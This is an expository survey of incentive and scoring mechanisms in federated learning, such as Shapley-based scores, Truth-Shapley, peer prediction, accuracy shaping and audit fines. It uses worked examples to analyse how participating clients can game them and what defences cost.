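Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each hold 2,000 similar records. The model gains 16 points from 1,000 records, 24 from 2,000, 28 from 3,000 and 30 from 4,000. With one account each, whichever hospital joins first adds 24 points and the other adds 6, so both have a Shapley value of 15. North then registers as two clinics with 1,000 records each. South is now equally likely to join first, second or last, adding 24, 12 or 6 points respectively, so its score falls to 14 and North's clinics together get the remaining 16.

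Lee and colleagues proved that splitting raises a client's expected score if all the data come from the same distribution and the learning curve meets a condition economists call prudence. Roughly, the benefit of each extra record must fall quickly at first and then more slowly. Many learning curves have this shape, including the one in the example.

They solve this by calculating a Shapley value for every record and adding up the values of each client's records. They proved that this is the only rule that satisfies versions of the four Shapley axioms and makes a client's score independent of how the others group their data. In the example, every 1,000 records are worth 7.5 points, so North gets 15 however many clinics it registers. The rule doesn't prevent copying, since copies count as extra records.

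It is also hard to use in federated learning. Even with the fast approximation in the paper, the number of model tests grows slightly faster than the number of records. The server would also have to ask clients to train on parts of their data, and it could not check which data they used.

### Using different data for different tests

A client that trains on request can choose its data to suit each test. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this a data overvaluation attack in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*. In their setting, the server scores blocks of data, such as a bank's records for one type of customer, after the joint model has been trained. For each group of blocks, the clients that hold them retrain a model on those blocks alone at the server's request.

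A client's total score is a weighted sum of the utilities of all these models. For the Shapley value, the weight on a group S other than the empty and full groups is:

weight(S) = [m(S) × n − m × s] × (s − 1)! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

Here n is the total number of blocks and m is the number that belong to the client. The group has s blocks, of which m(S) belong to the client. The weight is positive if the client has a larger share of the blocks in the group than of all blocks, and negative if it has a smaller share. A client therefore wants groups with positive weights to produce good models and groups with negative weights to produce bad ones.

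In the earlier example, suppose North and South each hold two blocks of 1,000 records, so North has half of all the blocks. When the server asks North to train on one block, North could instead train on both, or spoil the data.

| Group | Number of such groups | Weight in North's score | Honest utility | North's best choice | Utility after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block from North | 2 | +1/6 | 16 | Use both blocks | 24 |
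| One block from each hospital | 4 | 0 | 24 | Stay honest | 24 |
| One block from North, two from South | 2 | −1/6 | 28 | Spoil the data | 20 |

If spoiling the data makes the model 8 points worse, the two manipulations each add 2.67 points to North's score, raising it from 15 to 20.33, while South's falls to 9.67. Scoring the blocks separately prevents South from losing 1 point to a split, but allows it to lose 5.33 points in the retraining.

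The attack doesn't change the joint model, because the server trained it before the scoring began. An operator who watches only the model's accuracy would see no sign of the attack. The attack doesn't work against FedSV, the per-round Shapley value, because the server uses the same update from a client in every group it tests.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, which covered bank marketing, apartment rents, images, news and questions from Yahoo. Three clients held 8,000 training examples between them, divided into 9 to 11 blocks with different kinds of data. The experiments used three forms of federated learning:

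- In FedAvg, clients send their local models.
- In SplitFed, they send embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their data produced by the first part of the model.
- In FedMD, they send their models' predictions on a shared dataset.

They repeated each combination 15 times with a randomly chosen attacker. The attacker used its whole dataset to improve a model and distorted its data to make one worse. The table gives the average changes in score over all 21 combinations. It includes Beta Shapley, a variant of the Shapley value that weights group sizes differently.

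| Score | Attacker's score | Range across settings | Other clients' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +77% | +48% to +120% | −90% |
| Leave-one-out | +97% | +6.5% to +187% | 0% |
| Beta Shapley | +85% | +43% to +147% | −35% |
| Banzhaf value | +51% | +21% to +104% | −71% |

These are symmetric percentage changes, which are normally the change divided by the average of the old and new values, so they cannot exceed 200%. A 77% rise means the score is about 2.25 times as high as before. Since Shapley scores add up to the joint model's gain, the attacker's payment from a fixed budget would grow by the same factor.

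The other clients' leave-one-out scores didn't change because the attacker only has a reason to spoil the models that leave out one of its own blocks, and those models don't count towards anyone else's score. The other clients would still lose money if the server divided a fixed budget.

Hiding the make-up of each group from the clients helped only partly. A client still knows which of its own blocks the server has asked for, and can use that to estimate whether the group's weight is likely to be positive. With only this information, the attacker gained an average of 52% under the Shapley value and still gained 97% under leave-one-out.

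The attack can also harm the next model if the server uses the scores to choose data, because bad data could replace good. When the server selected blocks by their inflated Shapley values, the new model was on average 5% to 8% worse than one built on honest scores, depending on the selection rule. The largest drop was almost 39%, on the Yahoo questions.

### Truth-Shapley

Zheng and colleagues respond with Truth-Shapley, a score based on an idea from auctions. They call a score Bayesian incentive compatible if honest retraining maximises a client's own expected score and minimises the expected total of the other clients' scores, given what the client believes about the others' reports.

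Their theorem covers scores that are weighted sums of utilities and that add up to the joint model's gain. Such a score is incentive compatible in this sense if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The score depends only on models trained on complete datasets, with every client in a group contributing all its blocks.
- For a group smaller than the full federation, a client's score has no negative weight on the utility of any model that it helps to train.

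A client then gains nothing by spoiling a model. It also gains nothing by secretly using all its data, because it is already supposed to use all of it whenever its work affects its score.

Truth-Shapley first gives each client an ordinary Shapley value, treating the client's whole dataset as one player. It then uses the Shapley formula again to divide that value among the client's blocks. In the hospital example, North and South each get 15, and North can't change its total by misreporting when the server asks for one block.

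The theorem assumes each client believes that no data it could report would produce a better model, on average, than its real dataset. Zheng and colleagues argue that a client with better data would already have used them to train the joint model, because doing so would earn it more. This is reasonable for a hospital that wants the best model it can get, but less so for a bank that wants to keep its best records out of a model its rivals will use, or for a client that found a way to improve its data after the main training ended. The paper also excludes clients that want to sabotage the joint model.

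Truth-Shapley keeps efficiency and additivity, as well as symmetry and versions of the null-player axiom, both between clients and between the blocks of one client. It is the only score that satisfies all six properties. However, it can score identical blocks differently when different clients hold them. Suppose North has 2,000 records in two blocks and two clinics have one block of 1,000 each, as in the splitting example with the roles reversed. North's blocks get 7 points each and the clinics' get 8, although all four are equally useful.

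In the experiments, the attack changed clients' Truth-Shapley scores by 0%. This follows from the definition, because the attack manipulates models only where the weights make it profitable, and under Truth-Shapley they never do. In a more informative test, without an attack, the server used Truth-Shapley to choose blocks. The resulting models had average utilities of 63.8, 66.1 and 67.2 under three selection rules, compared with 63.7, 67.5 and 67.2 for the ordinary Shapley value. Truth-Shapley therefore selected data nearly as well as the ordinary Shapley value.

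Truth-Shapley also takes less computation than scoring all blocks at once. With three clients of three blocks each, scoring all blocks at once requires testing 2⁹ = 512 groups, while Truth-Shapley requires on the order of 2⁶ = 64. If the scores are used only to pay clients, the server can skip the block scores and test just eight groups.

But clients can still gain from duplicate accounts, because the client scores are ordinary Shapley values. A can raise its total from 12 to 14.67 by registering twice, and North can raise its total from 15 to 16 by splitting its data. Adding up record values, as Lee and colleagues suggest, would remove the gain from splitting, but it requires models trained on partial datasets, which Truth-Shapley cannot use. A federation that scores clients by retraining may therefore have to choose between preventing misreporting and preventing duplicate accounts, unless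 it can verify its members' identities. Verification is feasible for a few hospitals but much harder for an open network.

Truth-Shapley also doesn't prevent manipulation during the main training. A client that trains on the validation set or adds synthetic data at that stage changes the joint model, and can then use the same data honestly in the retraining. Although a client can't change its total score by misreporting partial datasets, it can shift points between its own blocks, which could matter if the server later selects blocks one by one.

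*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* proposes a mechanism to deter data sources from submitting duplicated or noisy data. It combines a semivalue, the family of scores that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values, with a valuation based on a validation set that the sources don't know. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no source gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof covers only Bayesian models, and the server has to keep the validation set secret.

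### Scores that clients compute themselves

Misreporting is easiest when clients calculate their own scores, as they must for leave-one-out under secure aggregation. Leave-one-out compares the final model with and without the client's update. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues point out that a client can also test the starting model with and without its update.

They propose a score called Fair-Private, or FP, that uses all four. It averages the client's leave-one-out score with the gain from adding its update to the starting model. The server then rescales the scores so that they add up to the joint model's utility:

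FP(i) ∝ ½ × [v(N) − v(N without i)] + ½ × [v({i}) − v(∅)]

For A this gives ½ × 4 + ½ × 20 = 12. B also gets 12 and C gets 10, so FP equals the Shapley value in this example. But A can raise its FP score to 17 by falsely reporting that the joint model would gain only 10 points without it, when the true figure is 30.

Their other score, Everybody-Else or EE, takes each client's score from the other clients' reports. Client j reports how much the rest of the group seems to add:

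report(j) = [v(N) − v({j})] + [v(N without j) − v(∅)]

To score client i, the server adds up the reports from all the other clients and rescales the sum as before. Each report covers everyone except the client making it, so i is included in every report in the sum, while each other client is missing from one. The sum should therefore reflect i's contribution more than anyone else's. The honest reports from A, B and C are 44, 44 and 48, so the sum is 44 + 48 = 92 for both A and B, and 44 + 44 = 88 for C.

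Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested these scores with nine clients on images of skin lesions, tumour tissue and brain scans, as well as CIFAR-10, and compared the rankings with those from per-round Shapley values. The average rank correlation ranged across the four datasets from 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out, 0.89 to 0.94 for FP and 0.89 to 0.95 for EE. All three scores became less accurate with more clients, but leave-one-out declined most. On CIFAR-10, its correlation fell from 0.79 with six clients to 0.43 with fifteen, while EE's fell from 0.96 to 0.86. FP and EE are clearly better than leave-one-out if clients report honestly.

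EE sums the other clients' reports to get each client's score, which is meant to stop clients from inflating their own scores. The paper acknowledges that a client can still lower the others' scores by reporting a low number. In a test with six clients, one client's report accounted for 13% to 31% of another's score. Suggested remedies include taking the median of the reports instead of the sum and looking for unusual reports.

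However, the proof that clients can't manipulate their own scores covers only the sums before the server rescales them. After rescaling, a client can raise its own score by lowering the others'. If A reports 0 instead of 44, its own sum stays at 92, but B's falls to 48 and C's to 44, so A gets half of the total.

| Score and behaviour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP, everyone honest | 12 | 12 | 10 |
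| FP, A exaggerates its contribution | 17 | 9.27 | 7.73 |
| EE, everyone honest | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11 |
| EE, A reports 0 | 17 | 8.87 | 8.13 |

Without rescaling, A's false report would harm the other clients but not change A's own score. It would still raise A's payment from a fixed budget.

EE also pays clients almost equally. If no report is negative, a client's share is at most 1/(n − 1), which is 12.5% in a federation of nine, where an equal share is 11.1%. Suppose eight clients contribute equally with no overlap and the ninth contributes nothing. With honest reports, each of the eight gets 11.1% of the total and the free rider gets 10.9%. If the total is 1,000 euros, the free rider gets only about 2 euros less than each of the others, which gives nobody much reason to train. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept that EE breaks the null-player axiom and call this a small trade-off, because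 a free rider can send noise that isn't strictly worthless. Their comparison of score sizes hides the problem because they first subtract the lowest score from all the others, which makes small differences look larger.

EE also makes duplicate accounts very profitable because it gives each account a nearly equal score. If A registers twice in the example and reports honestly from both accounts, its total EE score rises from 11.5 to 16.9, a gain of 5.4 points, compared with a gain of 2.67 under the Shapley value. The paper's threat model excludes clients with several accounts.

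## Can a scoring rule make honest work the best strategy?

Guarantees that honest work is a client's best strategy differ in their assumptions about the other clients and in which of the client's choices they cover. Truth-Shapley makes honest retraining the best strategy for a client that expects the others to be honest too, but it does not guarantee that honesty is the best strategy in the main training.

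Incentive compatibility comes in three main forms:

- **Dominant-strategy:** honesty is a client's best choice whatever the other clients do.
- **Nash:** honesty is a client's best choice as long as all the others are honest. The same rule may also have dishonest equilibria, in which everyone lies and no client gains by being the only one to stop.
- **Bayesian:** a client doesn't know what data the others hold, but honesty gives it the highest reward on average, given its beliefs about those data and assuming that the others are honest.

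Many results are also approximate, so a client may still gain by lying, but only by some small amount ε.

A scoring rule may make clients willing to join the federation, get them to supply enough data once they have joined, or get them to report truthfully. Clients are willing to join if they do at least as well inside the federation as outside it, a condition economists call individual rationality. Even a hospital that joins willingly and supplies the number of records a scheme is designed to draw out can pad that number with follow-up visits. Many schemes that their designers call incentive compatible or incentive-aware address only joining and supply, and assume the reports are truthful.

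### Scoring clients against each other

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest answers when nobody knows the right ones. For example, the server can give several clients the same unlabelled images and score each client's labels against another client's. Rewarding simple agreement would fail, because clients could all give every image the same label. The correlated-agreement rule therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance. It estimates this by comparing one client's label for one image with the other client's label for a different image.

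score = agreement on the same items − agreement on mismatched items

Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half of the images, and two clients have classifiers that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right on 64% of the images and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. They agree 50% of the time on mismatched images, so each scores 0.18, the difference between the two rates.

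| What the client reports | Agreement, same items | Agreement, mismatched items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, 80% right | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Honest answers, 90% right | 74% | 50% | 0.24 |
| "Yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The opposite of its classifier's answers | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| The same random string as its peer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

In every row but the last, the peer is honest and right 80% of the time. If the client's model has accuracy p and the peer's has accuracy q, the score is (2p − 1)(2q − 1)/2, so the client raises its score by improving its own model.

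In *Incentives for Federated Learning*, Liu and Wei (2020) applied this rule to federated models. They proved that truthful reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, whether the server compares a client's answers with true labels or another client's answers. They also proved that the more accurate of two yes/no classifiers gets the higher score if the two answers are equally common and the clients' errors are independent.

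When the answers are not equally common, the score can favour a less accurate model. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time and scores 0. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy is less accurate but scores 0.065 against a similar peer. A hospital would probably prefer the second model, but a federation that wants plain accuracy would be rewarding something other than accuracy.

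Liu and Wei tested the rule with two networks, each trained on 25,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the networks were 62% and 77% accurate. As Liu and Wei replaced more of a network's answers with wrong ones, up to half, its score fell in most situations. Without true labels, the scores fluctuated more once they switched over 35% of a network's answers between easily confused classes. The test shows that careless or spoiled answers cost money, but no client in it searched for a better way to cheat.

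### Removing the reward for flipped labels

In the full version of correlated agreement, the server works out which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance and rewards clients for those pairs, even when the two answers differ. Witt and colleagues point out that a client can therefore flip its labels without losing any reward. If one client answers 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other answers 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the server finds that opposite answers go together and gives both clients the full reward.

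Their rule, Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA), rewards only identical answers, as in the table above. It assumes that identical answers occur together more often than chance and that different answers do so less often. With two possible answers and independent errors, this only requires each client to be right more than half the time. They proved that honest reporting then earns the highest expected reward, tied only with all clients relabeling the answers in the same way, such as calling every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

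With KFCA, a server can compare either the clients' labels on a public dataset or the signs of their updates. The second method treats each parameter as a yes/no question about whether to move up or down, and it needs no test data. Witt and colleagues tried it on adapters, small sets of extra parameters used to fine-tune a language model, for general text, finance, medicine and code. Honest updates scored between 0.21 and 0.45, random and all-zero updates scored about zero, and updates with every sign flipped scored between −0.37 and −0.46.

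All clients in the adapter tests held the same amount of similarly distributed data. In a separate test, five clients held very different mixes of handwritten digits. The condition still held for every pair, but the honest reward was only 0.039. If two clients have no classes in common, the reward falls to zero however useful their data are. A client with rare data may also agree less with its peers because they have less data on cases like its own. If that leaves it right on only 70% of the shared items, it scores 0.12 instead of 0.18.

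A scoring rule has to pay enough for honest answers to cover the cost of producing them. At 100 euros per point, the client in the first row of the table earns 18 euros. If training costs 20 euros, the client is better off not training, even though it can't gain by misreporting what it has learned. In the adapter tests, clients that reused one of their own updates from two to five rounds earlier still earned something, but less than honest clients. Whether a client would be better off reusing updates depends on its training costs, which the experiments leave out.

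### Collusion and guessing

The last row of the table shows the best-known weakness of peer prediction. Two clients that share a random string, without looking at an image, score 0.50 against each other, nearly three times the honest score. Random pairing helps because the string scores zero against everyone else. If the server compares each of ten clients with the other nine, two colluders average only 0.056. At least five of the ten must share the string to beat the honest score.

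Both papers give limits on how many dishonest clients a rule can tolerate. Witt and colleagues proved that, with two equally common answers, honest clients still have a reason to be honest if fewer than half of all clients flip their labels. Their proof assumes that the flippers' answers are as noisy as everyone else's. Liu and Wei allow for better-informed attackers. Under their condition, the limit drops to 37.5% if honest clients are right 80% of the time and the attackers know every right answer.

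These limits concern whether honest clients should stay honest, so they don't rule out a profit for a small group that colludes more cleverly. Suppose two of the ten clients train one model between them and both submit its answers. Each scores 0.50 against the other and still scores 0.18 against each of the eight honest clients, for an average of 0.216. Their reward rises by a fifth and their training costs halve. An honest majority doesn't prevent this, because copied answers break the assumption that errors are independent.

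A client can do the same thing alone with a second account. If one of ten clients registers twice and sends identical answers from both accounts, its total score rises from 0.18 to 0.424. Witt and colleagues suggest that a network could require a deposit for each account or admit only known members. They leave tests against multiple accounts to future work.

The theorem also covers only clients that base their reports on what they learned from their own data, not clients that predict the combined update, as in the ACE attack. Suppose honest clients get 80% of the signs right and a predictor gets all of them right. Without any training, the predictor scores 0.30 against honest peers, who score 0.18 against each other. A real predictor would be less accurate, and would outscore honest clients only if it got more than 80% of the signs right. Witt and colleagues tested clients that repeated their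 own old updates, but not clients that predicted the combined update.

### Getting clients to join

A scheme that relies on clients to describe their own data can lose its best members. In *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024) study a server that asks each client how good its data are and then decides how many records to request. Among the clients it asks for data, those with worse data must send more because they gain more from the joint model, so every contributor claims to have the best data.

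Clients whose data really are the best then have to contribute no less than the others, and they receive a model made worse by other clients' poor data. They do better alone, so they leave. This lowers the average data quality, and the next-best clients leave too. Capitaine and colleagues proved that the only stable outcomes are that nobody joins or that only the client with the worst data does.

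Instead of asking clients about their data quality, the server estimates it by comparing a small sample of each client's data with reference data from the population the model will serve. Full membership is then a Nash equilibrium with high probability. However, the server has to see some of each client's records, which a federation of hospitals may forbid. The proof also covers only clients that leave one at a time, so a group with good data might still gain by setting up its own federation.

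### Getting clients to supply enough data

*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) proposes accuracy shaping as a way to stop clients from relying on everyone else's data. This method also rewards clients with better or worse copies of the model instead of money, but the quality of each copy depends on how much data the client supplied.

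Suppose a model trained on m records reaches an accuracy of 100 − 1,000/√m points, and each record costs a client the equivalent of 0.004 points. A client training alone stops at 2,500 records, because one more would add less than it costs. It gets 80 points and spends the equivalent of 10. If ten such clients pool their data and all receive the joint model, they still stop at 2,500 records in total, because any client that added another record would gain less than the record costs.

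With accuracy shaping, the server can offer a client 80 points for 2,500 records and slightly more than 0.004 points for each further record, until the client's copy is as good as the joint model. This makes each further record barely worth supplying.

| Arrangement | Records per client | Records in the joint model | Accuracy of each client's model | What each client keeps after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
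| Each client trains alone | 2,500 | None | 80 | 70 |
| All get the joint model | 250 | 2,500 | 80 | 79 |
| Accuracy shaping | About 6,500 | About 65,000 | 96 | 70 |

The joint model improves by 16 points, but the clients are worse off than when they shared freely, because they spend much more on data. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that free access may be better for welfare in the short term, but argue that more data is better in the long run. Collecting more data is a reasonable aim for a model that detects rare cancers, since patients outside the federation benefit too. Ten firms designing a scheme for themselves might prefer a rule that pushes them less hard to collect data.

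To set the rate at 0.004, the server has to know what a record costs each client. Karimireddy and colleagues also design accuracy curves that get clients to reveal their costs when the server doesn't know them, though the server gives up something in return. All versions assume that clients' data come from the same distribution and that the server receives the records it rewards. A client that could pad its 2,500 records with 4,000 copies would get the 96-point model for the cost of the 80-point one.

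Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, drop the assumption that clients have similar data. Each client wants to keep its error on its own kind of data below a set limit. Suppose two hospitals each see mostly one type of patient, with 2% of the other type. One record from each covers both types 96% of the time. If one hospital sends nothing, the other needs about 50 records on average to include one from its rarer type. Procaccia and colleagues proved that even the cheapest equilibrium can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation.

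In their scheme, clients describe their data distributions to a planner, who calculates a quota for each client and then reimburses its costs:

payment(i) = cost per record(i) × records supplied(i) + constant(i)

Because the payment cancels the cost, a client cares only about whether the quotas meet its accuracy target, and describing its data honestly leads to quotas that do. Procaccia and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy, but the argument seems to hold only if the other clients also describe their data correctly. If another client's description is wrong, the quotas may be too small, and a client could do better by exaggerating its own needs.

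The planner also has to know what each record costs the client. If it pays 10 cents for a record that costs 8, the client earns 2 cents per record and has a reason to describe its data in whatever way leads to a larger quota. If it pays too little, the client will want a smaller quota. In some projects, the planner could plausibly learn the cost from posted prices for labelling, but privacy risks have no such price. Someone also has to fund the reimbursements, though the constants can be negative, so that members pay part of the bill through a fee. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether clients have met their quotas is a problem when the data stay private, and point to cryptographic proofs and auditable records as possible solutions.

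*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) lets clients adjust how much data they use, without payments. In each round, a client trains on part of its data, then compares the benefits and drawbacks of using slightly more. It raises or lowers its dataset size, whichever helps it, and sends the new size to the server with its model. The server weights the models by these sizes. Under stated conditions, training converges, and the sizes converge to an equilibrium at which no client wants to change how much data it uses.

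This describes what self-interested clients will settle on, but it gives them no incentive to supply more. It also gives them no reason to be truthful, because a client can still increase its weight in the average by overstating its dataset size.

### Charging for dishonest updates

A client may want to send a false update even when nobody pays for contributions. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) considers firms that benefit when their rivals' models get worse. Its remedy is a charge that grows with the squared distance between a client's message and the average message:

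charge(i) = C × ‖message(i) − average message‖²

Suppose ten firms average their noisy estimates of the same quantity, and one of them adds random noise with variance s to its message. The average squared error of the joint estimate rises by s/100 for its rivals, but not for the firm, which can subtract the noise it added. The firm's expected charge rises by 0.81 × C × s. If a unit of its rivals' squared error is worth v to the firm, adding noise loses money whenever C is more than v/81. A small charge is enough because averaging divides the variance of the added noise by 100, while the charge applies to 81% of it.

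The rule doesn't require checking the firm's data, but it relies on all firms having the same kind of data. As with similarity scores, a firm with unusual customers would lose money even if it were honest.

Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, study clients that have different data and care only about their own accuracy. Such clients can still gain by exaggerating their updates. In one example, four clients want a single parameter to be 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and honest training settles on 1.25. If the first client triples its updates, training settles on 0.94. Its loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third client's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. The third client would then have reason to exaggerate too. In a simpler averaging game, Chakarov and colleagues found that when many clients can all scale their reports, everyone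 ends up with a larger error than if all had reported honestly.

They propose payments between clients that add up to zero, so the server needs no budget. A simple charge of this kind depends on the length of an update and not on its direction:

charge(i) = C × (squared length of update i − average squared length of the other updates)

If two clients both send updates of length 1, neither pays. If one sends an update of length 3 instead, that client pays the other 8C. A client whose update points in an unusual direction pays nothing extra unless the update is also longer than average.

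Chakarov and colleagues proved that under their payment rule a client gains at most ε by lying when the others are honest, and that its best update is close to the true one. The proof covers loss functions with a single minimum. In experiments on handwritten characters, tweets and lines from Shakespeare, the payments removed the incentive to manipulate, including under ordinary federated averaging. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) extends the idea to networks without a central server. Its payments add up to zero, and the gain from lying shrinks to nothing as training continues.

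These payments are meant to stop clients from exaggerating their updates, not from free riding. In the basic game that Chakarov and colleagues analyse, a client can lengthen its update or add noise to it, but cannot shorten it. Under the simple charge above, a free rider that sent an all-zero update would receive money from the clients that trained. Clients would therefore also need some other reason to train, such as a direct interest in a good model.

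### Which assumptions hold in practice

| Rule | What it secures | Does the server have to verify data? | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated agreement and KFCA | Honest answers | No | Independent errors, no copying, overlapping data |
| Quality estimates from samples | Joining | Yes | Reference data, no group departures |
| Accuracy shaping | Supply | Yes | Similar data, known costs in the basic version |
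| Reimbursement of costs | Supply and honest descriptions of data | Yes | Known costs, money to pay for the data |
| Incentive-aware averaging | A stable level of supply | It trusts reported sizes | Clients that report sizes honestly |
| Charge for distance from the average | Honest updates among competitors | No | Similar data |
| Charge for exaggerated updates | Nearly honest updates | No | Updates of similar length, other clients honest |

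The assumption that data can be verified is the hardest to meet, because the server in a federation normally has no access to the records. The assumption that clients hold similar data is nearly as hard to meet, since hospitals in different regions or banks with different customers often join because their data differ.

Even honest clients may not make independent errors. Witt and colleagues argue that clients train separately within a round, so their errors are independent given the model they all started from. But clients that fine-tune the same base model can inherit its mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, as before, but both get the same 10% of items wrong because of the base model. If their remaining errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items and score 0.32 instead of 0.18, although neither is more accurate. A client could therefore earn more by switching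 to the base model most others use.

Whether clients collude depends on who they are. A few competing pharmaceutical firms under contract are unlikely to share answers, and each can register only once. In an open network, one owner may control more than half of the accounts, so KFCA can lose the honest majority it relies on even if no two people collude.

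## Do hidden tests, audits and penalties remove the incentive to game?

An operator that can't rely on its scoring rule to make honesty the best strategy can try to enforce honesty by hiding the validation set, auditing some of the clients and fining the ones it catches gaming. These measures work against different kinds of gaming, and part of the burden falls on honest clients.

### What a hidden test prevents

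Clients can't train on validation examples they have never seen, so a hidden test prevents the most direct way to inflate a validation score.

Hiding the test data does little against most other attacks. The attacker in the ACE experiments didn't need the server's test data, and neither did the client that made synthetic images of its missing classes. A client with a second account earns extra credit whatever the test contains.

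Hiding the test also keeps information from honest clients. A hospital can't recalculate its own payment, find out which patients the model gets wrong, or notice that the test contains hardly any children. If one member of a consortium runs the server, the others have to trust that member, which still knows the test.

The server could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set before each round and the set itself afterwards. Clients could then confirm that the server hadn't swapped the test set, and recalculate any score that depends only on their own update. But the server would need new examples for each round. At 1,000 examples a round, a 60-round run would use 60,000 labelled examples.

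### How scores leak the hidden test

Most servers will reuse their test data, and each score they release then reveals a little about it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this in machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard shows how accurately entrants predict hidden labels. It describes an entrant who repeatedly submits random yes/no answers. About half of these submissions score slightly above 50% by luck, and a majority vote among them combines their small advantages into a higher score.

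With k submissions and n hidden labels, the vote's accuracy on those labels exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n), while its accuracy on any other data stays at 50%. Zheng (2015) ran the attack on 1,000 hidden labels in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* and reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They used a holdout set of 10,000 examples to help choose 500 attributes, then tested the finished classifier on the same set, where it appeared to be over 63% accurate.

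Federated clients get fewer attempts. If a client could submit labels directly and received one exact score in each of 60 rounds, the voting attack on 1,000 yes/no labels would reach about 58% accuracy. Twenty accounts that pooled their scores would reach about 81%. Real clients send updates instead of labels, and their scores often depend on what other clients send, so they should learn the labels more slowly.

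### Releasing less information

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The leaderboard's error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the rule to 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating competition, the ranking hardly changed.

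The Ladder suits competitions better than payments. It tracks each entrant's best result so far, while a server that pays by the round has to score every client in every round. Payments also reveal scores. A client that earns 10 euros per point can work out its score from the amount it receives, so the server would have to round or delay the payments too.

The steps between scores also have to be large. According to Zheng, steps of 0.1 require on the order of 1,000 test examples, and steps of 0.01 require a million. A consortium with 1,000 test examples could therefore report accuracy only in steps of about ten percentage points, but many clients contribute less than one point. Extra accounts make this worse, because the safe step size grows with the cube root of the number of accounts one participant holds. The Ladder gives no protection against someone who opens a new account for every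 submission.

Dwork and colleagues propose a different filter, Thresholdout, which compares a model's results on training data and on the hidden set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

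In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy, but its answers could be off by up to four percentage points. A federated server would also need a second, open validation set to compare with the hidden one, because it can't see the clients' training data. And a client that deliberately overfitted to the open set could use up the budget for everyone.

### How large does a fine have to be?

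In the earlier example, client A gained 267 euros a round by registering twice. Suppose an audit catches a gaming client with probability p = 0.10 and wrongly accuses an honest one with probability q = 0.01. With a gain of g and a fine of F:

advantage of gaming over honesty = g − (p − q) × F

Gaming stops being profitable when the penalty F exceeds g/(p − q), which is 267/0.09, or about 2,967 euros. At that penalty, an honest client loses on average 1% of F, about 30 euros a round, to false accusations.

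| Chance of catching a gaming client | Chance of accusing an honest client | Smallest fine that deters | Cost to an honest client per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | €2,967 | €30 |
| 1% | 0.1% | €29,667 | €30 |
| 50% | 1% | €545 | €5 |
| 10% | 5% | €5,340 | €267 |
| 3% | 11% | None | Not applicable |

Auditing a tenth as often raises the fine tenfold, but the cost to honest clients stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of p to q. Better evidence therefore helps them more than frequent audits do. The last row resembles the ACE tests, in which filters flagged the attacker less often than they flagged honest clients, so a fine based on those filters would reward gaming.

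Honest clients don't all face the same risk of being fined. If client C's unusual data make it look suspicious 5% of the time, a fine of 2,967 euros costs it an average of 148 euros a round out of its pay of 1,000. The server could share the fines it collects among the other clients, so that an all-honest federation would get its money back on average. But clients would then profit whenever a rival was accused.

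### Deposits and clients who leave

A server can collect a penalty only from money it can withhold or recover from the client. If A registers twice and earns 1,467 euros that round, cancelling the whole payment recovers less than half of the required 2,967 euros. A company with limited liability may be unable to pay the rest, and the owner of an anonymous account can abandon it without paying.

The usual solution is to require a deposit or to hold back about two and a half rounds of A's ordinary pay. If clients can afford a deposit of only 1,000 euros, p − q must exceed 0.267, so audits that falsely accuse 1% of honest clients must catch about 28% of clients who game their scores.

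Expulsion can replace part of the fine when membership is valuable. If a client makes a profit of 100 euros a round, the threat of expulsion would deter it from taking 267 euros now only if it expected about 35 more rounds, so the threat fails near the end of a project. Expelling clients after one accusation is also harsh, because a 1% chance of false accusation per round would remove 63% of honest clients within 100 rounds.

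Honest clients can leave as well, and their departure can set off others. Suppose membership is worth 100 euros a round times the number of members, and ten hospitals have costs of 80, 180, 280 and so on up to 980 euros. With all ten inside, membership is worth 1,000 euros and everyone stays. If false accusations cost each hospital 30 euros, membership is worth only 970, and the hospital with costs of 980 leaves. With nine members, it is worth 900 minus the same 30, or 870, so the hospital with costs of 880 leaves too, and so on until none remain.

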